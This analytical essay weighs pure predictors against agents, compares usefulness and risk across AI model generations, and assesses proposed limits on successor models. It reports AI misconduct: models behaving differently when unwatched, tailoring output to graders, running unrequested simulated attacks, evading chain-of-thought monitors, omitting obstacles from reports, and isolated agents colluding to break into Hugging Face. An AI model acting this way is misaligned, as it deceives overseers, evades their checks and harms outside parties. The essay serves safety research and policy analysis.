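*Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski et al., 2026) found that reinforcement learning can also widen the gap between how a model behaves when it is watched and when it isn't. In a model that had first been given certain traits, the gap grew from 1–18 percentage points to 43–95, depending on the task. Models without those traits mostly showed no such change, so the paper does not attribute it to reinforcement learning alone. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on scheming, warns against confusing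 what a model can do with what it tends to do. Experiments on specially prepared models are mainly evidence of what a model can do.

It is still unclear whether reinforcement learning creates an agent or reshapes the character that the model predicts. A model that follows the grader might be predicting an ambitious exam candidate. In a discussion under *Metagaming matters for training evaluation and oversight*, one commenter observed that models which misbehave after capabilities training often reason their way to the conclusion that the developers wanted the bad action, unlike the malicious character of emergent misalignment. A commenter under *The persona selection model* pointed to *AI 2027*, a scenario of AI development in which heavy reinforcement learning gradually distorts the existing character without replacing it.

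Marks and colleagues accept that agency can arise without any character. Programs that learned chess and Go entirely by playing against themselves had no human text to imitate, yet they pursue victory very effectively. Language models may not need to learn agency this way, because they already have characters that can pursue goals. Marks and colleagues did not notice the character hypothesis becoming less useful during 2025, when developers greatly expanded training after pretraining, but they think further expansion could make it less useful.

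### Consequences for the case for predictors

Bengio's worry about predicting human text has fairly good support. Models do pick up patterns of conduct from their training text, and the blackmail results suggest that they can act on those patterns before any reinforcement learning. Hubinger and colleagues expect a model's conduct to depend on whom it is predicting, and this view also has some support, because a change of name made Claude Sonnet 4 behave differently. This lets users steer a predictor, but it also means that a careless prompt can bring out a bad character.

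The results from the o3 run favour keeping training purely predictive, because a model that has never been rewarded for outcomes has had no chance to learn what its grader likes. This supports LawZero's consequence-invariant training. It also suggests that restricting a model to forecasting may help much less if developers have trained it with reinforcement learning, because the model might still tailor its forecasts to whoever scores them.

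None of these experiments shows how a far stronger pure predictor would behave. Tice and colleagues trained small models, and most of the larger models in the other studies had gone through further training. A stronger predictor might be better at separating facts from the aims of the people who report them, but it might also be better at predicting a patient, strategic deceiver. Tice and colleagues cite evidence that pretraining has more influence on larger models, which could strengthen either tendency.

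### An experiment to separate the hypotheses

The coin test could be the basis for a better experiment because the correct probability is known. Researchers would pretrain models of several sizes, then train three versions of each with equal amounts of additional compute. One version would get more predictive training, another would learn to imitate a particular character, and the third would get reinforcement learning on task results.

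All the versions would then estimate known probabilities in many kinds of text, such as news reports, fiction and computer code. Some of the outcomes would help an AI to gain resources or avoid replacement, and others would make no difference to it. A pure predictor should not overestimate the probability of the useful outcomes more than that of the others. If later training has only selected a character, the model should do so mainly where that character appears. An agent would do so in every kind of text.

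Average prediction loss would be a poor substitute for this test. If a model gives a fair coin a 55% chance of landing the useful way, its expected loss is only 0.005 higher than if it gave 50%, so training does little to correct the error and nobody would notice it in the average. A five-point bias would be obvious over thousands of questions designed to reveal it.

The most informative comparison would be among the purely predictive versions. If they favored useful outcomes, and did so more strongly as they grew, that would count heavily against both Hubinger's and Bengio's proposals. Repeating the pretraining without text about AI would show whether this tendency came from imitating AI systems in stories. If only the versions with reinforcement learning favored useful outcomes, the case for purely predictive training would be much stronger.

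The main obstacle is the amount of computing required. Each model that Tice and colleagues trained took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a specialised AI chip. A model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much text, would take roughly 2 million hours, and the experiment requires several such models. Researchers would also need to examine the models' internal activity, because an agent that recognised the questions as a test could answer them all honestly.

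## How usefulness and risk have changed from one model generation to the next

Whether to use a weaker model fully or a stronger one only for prediction depends partly on how quickly usefulness and risk grow. Developers and outside testers have published a lot of information about what successive models can do, but much less for comparing their safety.

### Measuring usefulness and risk

A model is more useful if it can complete harder tasks or speed up research more. The best-known measure of tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, testers time skilled people on more than a hundred tasks,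 mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. They run the model on the same tasks and fit a curve of its success rate against task length:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 16 hours and β is 1, the model completes 94% of one-hour tasks, 80% of four-hour tasks and 29% of 40-hour tasks. Its 99% horizon on the same curve would be about ten minutes, so it might still need supervision on short jobs where mistakes are serious. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

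The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results on many standard tests into a single score. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that, among the models METR has tested, a gain of about five points on the index corresponds to a doubling of the 80% horizon.

Risk has more parts. For a model that acts outside its instructions, we can write it as a product:

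expected harm = exposure × tendency × capability for harm

Exposure is the number of tasks people give the model, adjusted for how much access it has. Tendency is the share of those tasks in which the model does something it wasn't told to do, and capability for harm is the average damage when that happens. If someone deliberately misuses the model, their intentions replace the model's tendency.

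A count of incidents reflects only the first two factors, and it rises with use even if models improve. OpenAI's agents used to do half of an eight-hour workday per researcher each day and now do 5.7 workdays, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the company's figures. Suppose a company's agents do a million tasks a year and go outside their instructions once in every 100,000 tasks, causing 10 incidents. If use grows by the same factor as at OpenAI and the next model misbehaves half as often, the company will have 57 incidents, and the count alone would make the better-behaved model look nearly six times as dangerous. If each incident also does twice as much damage because the new model is more capable, expected harm is about 11 times as high.

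More use also means more useful work, so expected harm per completed task is a fairer comparison. Calculating it requires figures for both incidents and use.

### Generations from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra

The table gives each model's time horizon, Epoch index score and a safety measure. A dash means there is no figure. The horizons up to Claude Opus 4.6 are rounded figures from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The index scores are from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra. The percentages in the last column are the share of test runs in which a model completed a simulated attack that nobody had asked for.

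| Model | Date | METR 50% time horizon | Epoch index | Safety measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 125.8 | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 142.3 | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 150 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (range 5 to 66), very noisy | – | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | At least 16 hours, unreliable | – | – |
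| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | No robust estimate | – | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | – | – | "Very low" misalignment risk (Anthropic) |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week, unconfirmed | 167 | 29.2% (before release) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | – | – | "Low" misalignment risk (Anthropic) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | – | About level with Claude Fable 5.2 | Similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests (OpenAI) |

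The long horizons are much less certain than the short ones. METR calls estimates above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was using in May 2026, because few were long enough to challenge the newest models. The set of tasks also affects the results for older models. METR first estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks and put GPT-5's horizon at over three and a half hours. That estimate later fell when METR corrected a statistical mistake.

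*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November, using a new set of tasks that includes much longer and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on another outlet's account of the update, reports a horizon of about a work week for GPT-6 Astra and says that horizons now double about every 3.6 months.

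The Epoch index makes the work-week figure more believable. It rose 17 points in the 13 months from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. If five points mean one doubling, that is 3.4 doublings, or a factor of about 10.6. Multiplying GPT-5's three hours by 10.6 gives about 32 hours, fairly close to a 40-hour week. But the two measures aren't independent, since both rely heavily on tasks that a program can mark right or wrong.

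OpenAI's leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's own version of the index, according to the same Russian report. Epoch estimates that leading models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. By either measure, capability has grown quickly and fairly steadily, with no sign yet of slowing.

### Test tasks and real work

Agents complete far shorter tasks in practice than in METR's tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks on their own. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If GPT-6 Astra succeeds half the time on tasks of about a work week in METR's tests, the task length at which agents succeed half the time in OpenAI's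 own work is less than a tenth of that.

Success also depends on the kind of work. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved, so the rise between March and October may not be due to better models alone.

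Naam, who thinks test results have misled forecasters, estimates from company data that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Extrapolations from the Epoch index give 80% horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam also finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

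METR expected part of this gap. Its tasks are self-contained and come with clear criteria for success, and the people it timed were new to each task. An employee who knows the project would finish sooner, perhaps up to ten times as fast, so a task that METR counts as 10 hours might take that employee only one. By Naam's estimates, that still leaves a factor of three or four unexplained. Most of the rest probably arises because real jobs are messier than the test tasks. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

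Still, the success rate on research tasks that take two to four hours doubled in seven months. Models are less useful in practice than their headline time horizons suggest, but their usefulness has clearly grown.

### How much AI speeds up research

In the 2024 thought experiment, a fully used model made safety research ten times as fast. The best measurements of a real speed-up come from Anthropic and concern research on making models more capable. The company's threshold for stricter precautions is AI speeding up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report placed its models below that threshold. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones.) In September, Anthropic still found no sustained twofold speed-up.

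METR reached a different conclusion on 5 November, after four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. Thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the main results. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged overall that Anthropic was now improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

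New models account for some of the change since September. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave a figure of 1.7 in its safety report on Claude Haiku 5.5, and that METR's estimate is higher because it includes models Anthropic had not released. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

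The share of the acceleration that comes from AI is less certain. METR's best guess is about 80%, so if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not responsible. But Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. These accounts overlap, since METR also thinks other causes mattered a lot in late 2025.

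Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts as protecting information that could help competitors. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but thought it was hard to say exactly how much.

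Anthropic's employees give much higher figures. In informal polls and interviews, users of its best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That is double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered the poll answers very weak evidence, since people gave them with little thought and a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

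The two figures could both be roughly right. If AI made a share *s* of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, Amdahl's law would give an overall speed-up of:

1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/12)

The overall speed-up is 1.9 when *s*, the share of the work that AI accelerates, is about 0.52. To reach a tenfold speed-up, AI would have to accelerate about 98% of the work by the same factor. The last steps that still need people or computing time are therefore the main obstacle to the speed-up imagined in 2024.

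A survey of 101 people in OpenAI's research division suggests a similar overall effect. The median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep their coding agents for three months. If output were proportional to headcount, the remaining 60% would be doing the whole team's work, so the agents made each person about 1.7 times as productive. The question was hypothetical and the conversion is crude, but the result is much closer to METR's estimate than to 12.

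### Safety research and judgement

None of these figures measures the speed of safety research, the subject of the 2024 comparison. Encouragingly, automated researchers in an August 2026 study mitigated all ten of the alignment failures they targeted. That is real safety work, but they had fixed targets because the failures were already known. Safety researchers also have to find failures nobody has noticed and decide whether a proposed test would detect them.

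For METR's November update, researchers asked models to design new tests of AI systems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI staff who work on safety and post-training credited people with all the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although models helped implement them. Some who work on pretraining described developing certain solutions jointly with an agent.

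Current models therefore seem to help safety researchers most with implementation and with problems someone has already defined. A tenfold speed-up of the whole field would require models with much better judgement, or research that needs much less of it. The speed-up in safety research may be smaller than METR's doubling for capabilities research, because the doubling comes from work whose results are easier to check.

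### Simulated attacks and alignment ratings

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave models cybersecurity tasks in a full simulation and recorded whether they attacked targets outside the scope of the task. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which block dangerous requests and outputs, were off for the Astra tests, so the 29.2% figure doesn't describe the product that the public uses.

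The rate is 4.6 times as high for Astra, but this doesn't show that Astra was 4.6 times as willing to attack. A model has to attempt an attack and then succeed:

P(completed attack) = P(attempt) × P(success, if attempted)

If both models had attempted attacks in 30% of runs, success rates of 21% for Sol and 97% for Astra would produce almost exactly these results. If every attempt had succeeded, the whole difference would come from how often each model attacked. Expected harm is the same in both cases because it depends on the product of the attempt and success rates. The distinction still matters greatly to developers, since better training might reduce the attempts while leaving useful skills intact.

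In the same year, OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks. Comparing this with the attack rate can't establish that risk is growing faster than usefulness, because the two have no common unit and one pair of models is too few to show a trend. A fair test would follow several generations on the same useful tasks and the same opportunities for harm, with the same safeguards.

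Anthropic's own assessments moved in the same direction. The company rated the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) as "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and "low" for Claude Opus 5.5, released two months later. The steps between these ratings have no fixed size, so we can't tell how large the increase was or compare it directly with the attack rates. Still, a developer has little commercial reason to exaggerate the risk of its new model.

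### Less visible reasoning

Reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts is one of the main ways to catch a dangerous plan early. OpenAI has said that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. According to its safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the newer model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitoring in some tests. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and both it and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

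Monitoring a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), is less useful the more the model can do without it. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a rough estimate that, without CoT, GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take people between 15 and 40 minutes. The UK AI Security Institute's figure, for mathematics only, is 30 minutes. In an earlier paper, the researchers who made the first estimate gave a median forecast that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes around the end of the decade.

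The estimate is uncertain because few of the tasks were long. It concerns ability and doesn't show that Astra conceals plans, but it does support the argument that a weaker model's work is easier to inspect.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to understand how the evaluation would score them, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI and Apollo Research had measured similar attention to graders during reinforcement learning, but in this case it led to damage outside a test.

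The breach also shows how much risk depends on the number of agents running. Suppose each agent independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting an attack. Testing one agent a few dozen times would probably have revealed nothing wrong, but the chance that at least one of 1,200 agents would start an attack is 1 − 0.999^1200, or about 70%. The actual agents weren't independent, since they could communicate and recruit others.

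The breach is hard to use as a comparison between generations because it doesn't show what 1,200 agents built on an older model would have done. Less capable agents might have been just as likely to attempt an attack but failed. The breach also changed how OpenAI used its staff. The time its researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September, and it rose faster after the company responded to the incident.

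### Cases in which a newer model is safer

Some results go the other way. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote much less often about being tested than an earlier version of GPT-5.5 did. Kutasov and colleagues also showed that a developer can make an existing model behave much better by training it on ethical advice. If such methods keep improving, models' tendency to misbehave could fall from one generation to the next.

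Capability for harm doesn't rise evenly either. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra on some of OpenAI's biological tests, but one outside tester found large improvements in biology. Irregular, an outside company, found no improvement in its cyber abilities, while the UK AI Security Institute placed it among the most capable models in that field.

OpenAI also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. Thezvi thinks this means OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become less informative when models recognise them and the same score is less reassuring for a more capable model. Hobbhahn's findings on test awareness lend some support to the first point. But if an equal score counts as bad news as well as a worse one, the tests can hardly ever favour the newer model. Tests that a model can't distinguish from ordinary work would provide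 better evidence than these scores.

Developers can also reduce exposure. OpenAI has expanded its monitoring, contained its models more tightly during training and testing, and restricted who may use versions that refuse fewer cybersecurity requests. These measures could make a newer model less risky in use than its predecessor, even if it were more capable and just as prone to misbehave. They are harder to maintain if someone steals the model.

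### Cheaper models close to the frontier

In 2024, the commenter planned to get as much as possible from a less capable model. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.1 Sol, a smaller model, comes close to Astra at about a fifth of the cost, which is one sign that this plan could work. The newer GPT-6.2 Sol likewise scores very close to GPT-6.2 Astra on OpenAI's version of the Epoch index, although the two differ substantially on several other tests. For customers whose work resembles the tests in the index, the smaller model probably provides most of the value.

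The difference is larger in AI research. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra, but not Sol, met its High threshold for self-improvement, which concerns a model's ability to speed up AI research. Going without Astra might therefore matter more to a developer who wanted to accelerate safety research than to an ordinary customer.

Sol also doesn't show that the world could have stopped at an earlier generation without losing much. Small models improve because developers learn better ways to train them. If OpenAI used Astra, or research done to build it, in making Sol, then Sol's low price is partly a result of building the larger model. A better test would take a model released a year or more ago, use current methods to bring out its full capabilities, and compare it with the newest models on real work. Ye and colleagues did something like this for forecasting and nearly closed the gap, but forecasting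 has many questions with known answers to use for further training.

A lower price doesn't make a model safer. OpenAI places both GPT-6.2 models at its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework, and at High for biological and chemical risks. If Sol costs a fifth as much as Astra, the same budget pays for five times as many runs, so total expected harm falls only if a Sol run is expected to do less than a fifth as much harm as an Astra run.

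A cheaper model can also make up for lower ability through repeated attempts. Suppose the larger model succeeds at a difficult task 60% of the time and the smaller one 40%. For the price of one attempt with the larger model, a user can make five with the smaller one. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. This helps an attacker who needs to break in only once as much as it helps a programmer who can test each result.

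Sol's weaker ability to improve AI systems may be a safety advantage. A developer that replaced Astra with Sol, keeping the same tasks and access, would keep that advantage, but might lose it by spending the savings on running five times as many agents.

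## What a limit on successor models would restrict, and how it could be checked

A developer who wants to use today's model fully but build nothing stronger needs to know what counts as stronger. Governments or developers could limit the computing power used in training, how accurately a model predicts text, what it can do, or how soon it may help build the next one. Some of these limits would forbid a stronger predictor even if nobody connected it to a tool.

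### Training compute

In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states that limits the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no approval, those between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and the coalition would prohibit anything larger.

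Developers had already exceeded the upper limit. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10²⁴. Under the limit, people could keep using existing models but could not train another on that scale. The researchers chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, each model that Tice and colleagues trained to study the effects of text about AI would have taken about 3 × 10²² FLOP, enough to need the coalition's approval. A model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much text, would take about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The limit would rule out repeating their experiment on that scale, although the results would help to show whether strong predictors are safe.

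A fixed cap also weakens with time, because better algorithms and data produce the same capability from less compute. If the compute required falls by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years a run at the cap does the work of a much larger one:

equivalent compute = cap × *g*^*t*

| Years after the cap takes effect | Threefold gain each year | Sixfold gain each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 times the cap | 6 times |
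| 2 | 9 times | 36 times |
| 5 | 243 times | 7,776 times |

If training efficiency improves threefold each year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match the original training of DeepSeek-R1 after about 15 months, or after about nine months if it improves sixfold. MIRI's researchers want a halt that could last for decades. The coalition could lower the cap to offset the efficiency gains, but smaller runs need fewer chips and are easier to hide.

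For this reason the draft also prohibits research that advances toward superintelligence, including research on better algorithms. If the ban held, *g* would fall toward 1 and the cap would stay effective. The researchers thought their plan would be technically sufficient if states adopted it immediately, but warned that advances in AI could weaken it. Progress has sped up since then. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes a METR employee who, writing in a personal capacity, thinks a very large part of the acceleration comes from more efficient use of compute.

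Compute can also be used just to identify the developers who must follow other rules. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, a framework that Anthropic published in June 2026 would cover developers who train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic proposed eventually switching to measures of capability, since the compute needed to train a dangerous model will probably fall. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large developers as companies, partly because a system's abilities also depend on its scaffolding and the computing power used to run it. Such a rule doesn't go out of date when algorithms improve, but the law still has to specify what those companies may not build.

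### Prediction loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to agree on a limit that takes better algorithms into account. His essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* (OpenAI, 22 November 2026) proposes common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to reading a model's chain of thought. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on perplexity would be a minimum.

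OpenAI's figure for GPT-4 is 0.91, which cannot be a perplexity in the usual sense, because even a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. The essay's figures are log-perplexity, which is the average loss per token, measured on code from OpenAI's own codebase that the company keeps out of training. If the logarithms are natural ones, as is usual in machine learning, the figures convert as follows:

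| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the actual next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.27 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further new capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% |

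Pachocki doesn't know what the capabilities in the last row will be. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) points out that this range is an extrapolation and not the limit he wants the industry to adopt. He hasn't set a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

He defends the measure by arguing that tests of particular skills go out of date, while prediction loss has remained informative since the early GPT models. He also thinks AI could discover many improvements to pretraining as soon as 2027, faster than people learn to monitor the results. A better pretraining algorithm would improve models without exceeding a compute cap, but the improvement would show up in the loss.

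Pachocki himself names several weaknesses. Developers use different test texts, mixtures of training data and ways of dividing text into tokens, so their scores are hard to compare. Suppose one model divides a 1,000-byte file into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.90 per token, and another divides it into 300 tokens with an average loss of 0.75. Both have a total loss of 225, so they predict the file equally well, but only the second would break a limit that bars average losses below 0.80.

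Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggests reporting bits per byte instead. This is the total loss in bits divided by the length of the file in bytes, and it is 0.32 for both models. Microsoft could compare MAI-2 Base directly with OpenAI's models only because it uses the same tokens and has access to OpenAI's test set.

The measure also doesn't capture capability gains made after pretraining. Chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without reducing its perplexity. On OpenAI's graph, thezvi finds little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. GPT-5, released between them, had a far longer time horizon than GPT-4, so a limit slightly below GPT-4's loss might have allowed most of that gain. OpenAI's pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, so the measure is more relevant to 2026 than to the years before.

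Nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach on this code, either. Lowering the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 13% of the avoidable loss if the minimum were 0.30, but 38% if it were 0.60. Pachocki expects small reductions near the minimum to bring larger gains in intelligence, so equal changes to the limit could allow very different gains in capability.

### Capability thresholds

On 30 November 2026, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic called for limits tied more directly to capability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, proposes "evolving limits" on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. The limits would apply even to perfectly aligned AI, because people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before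 passing each of a series of thresholds. Altman and Brockman favour setting the thresholds by perplexity, alongside other tests. They want permission to pass the first threshold to depend mainly on whether people can monitor the model.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes five principles for legislation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes them in detail. Frontier companies would assess the risks of each new frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, without waiting for its release. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to develop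 its successors. Amodei would also block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He prefers this to a cap on compute, but he leaves the thresholds to a qualified agency and proposes no values.

He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A bill from US Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go further and permanently ban AI too powerful for people to control.

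Capability is closer to what people worry about than compute or loss, but it is harder to limit in advance. A developer can calculate the compute for a training run before starting it and can monitor the loss as training proceeds. Most capabilities can be measured only once a model exists to test, and by then somebody could steal it. Regulators could require developers to pause training and test at intermediate points, although these tests may miss abilities that emerge later in training.

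A limit "relative to people" also needs a way to combine very uneven abilities. AI forecasters have begun to win contests against people, but when models designed tests for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful. An average score would be a poor measure of either ability. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman describes the proposal as a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot.

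### Waiting periods, compute shares and risk limits

Amodei's proposed waiting period would initially last 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it. During that time, developers could use a much more capable new model for safety work but not to advance the next frontier models. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account from Freedom Bunker, reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for its own new models.

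The comparison makes sense if each model speeds up work on the next. Suppose developing the next generation takes 180 days with the older models, and the newest model would make this research either twice or ten times as fast.

| Wait before the newest model may help | Days to the next generation, twice as fast | Days to the next generation, ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 18 |
| 14 days | 97 | 31 |
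| 60 days | 120 | 72 |
| 90 days | 135 | 99 |
| 9 months | 180 | 180 |

A 60-day wait adds a third to the time in the first case and quadruples it in the second, so it restrains a runaway acceleration more than an ordinary one. But the effect weakens over several generations, because every model whose wait has ended can work on the next one from the start. Eventually these models might finish the next one before the newest model is allowed to help, and the agency would then have to lengthen the wait.

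The nine-month figure comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) describes four rules the US government could impose on domestic companies. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their compute to run models for customers.

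Their second option would reserve perhaps 70% of a company's compute for customers and 25% for safety work, leaving 5% for everything else. A company that had been using half its compute to develop models would have to cut that share to 5%, apart from the safety work. The government would measure capabilities with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index and adjust the shares if models were still improving too quickly.

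Under the third option, companies would have to wait perhaps nine months after a model finished training before using it for AI research. This would slow progress and delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or pass on its own aims to its successor. Lifland and colleagues recommend adopting either this rule or the compute shares, not both.

The fourth option, which they consider the best if done well, would limit risk itself. Independent assessors would estimate how much danger each company was creating, and the law might, for example, require less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. The exact limit matters because a company that stayed at 1% every month for a year would run a total risk of about 11%.

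### Effects on predictors, specialised systems and existing models

The six kinds of limit would treat these systems very differently:

| What the rule limits | Stronger pure predictor | Specialised system | Further training of an existing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Forbidden above the cap | Subject to the same cap, unless the parties make an exception | Depends on whether earlier training counts |
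| Prediction loss | Forbidden | Outside the limit if it doesn't predict text | Mostly allowed |
| Capability | Forbidden above a threshold unless safeguards keep up | Allowed unless a threshold covers its field | Restricted if capability rises enough |
| New models' use in AI research | Allowed, with a delay before it helps build successors | Affected only if it does AI research | Depends on when an update counts as a new model |
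| Shares of compute | Slowed by lack of compute | Slowed if a covered company builds it | Slowed by lack of compute |
| Assessed risk | Allowed if assessors find the risk low enough | Allowed on the same condition | Allowed on the same condition |

A limit on prediction loss is the worst fit for the proposals to rely on predictors, because Hubinger and colleagues need a model that predicts text better, and such a model has a lower loss. Promising never to use the model as an agent wouldn't help, because the limit would apply however the model was used. The limit would better suit the proposal of the commenter who argued in 2024 for making full use of a weaker model, since developers could still improve an existing model with better prompts, tools and reinforcement learning.

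That could make the remaining models less safe. If reinforcement learning were the main legal way to improve models, companies would presumably do more of it. In the o3 experiment, reinforcement learning made the model more responsive to whoever was grading it. Pachocki's "other measurements" would have to cover gains from later training. Otherwise, a limit meant to allow time for safety would steer developers away from purely predictive training.

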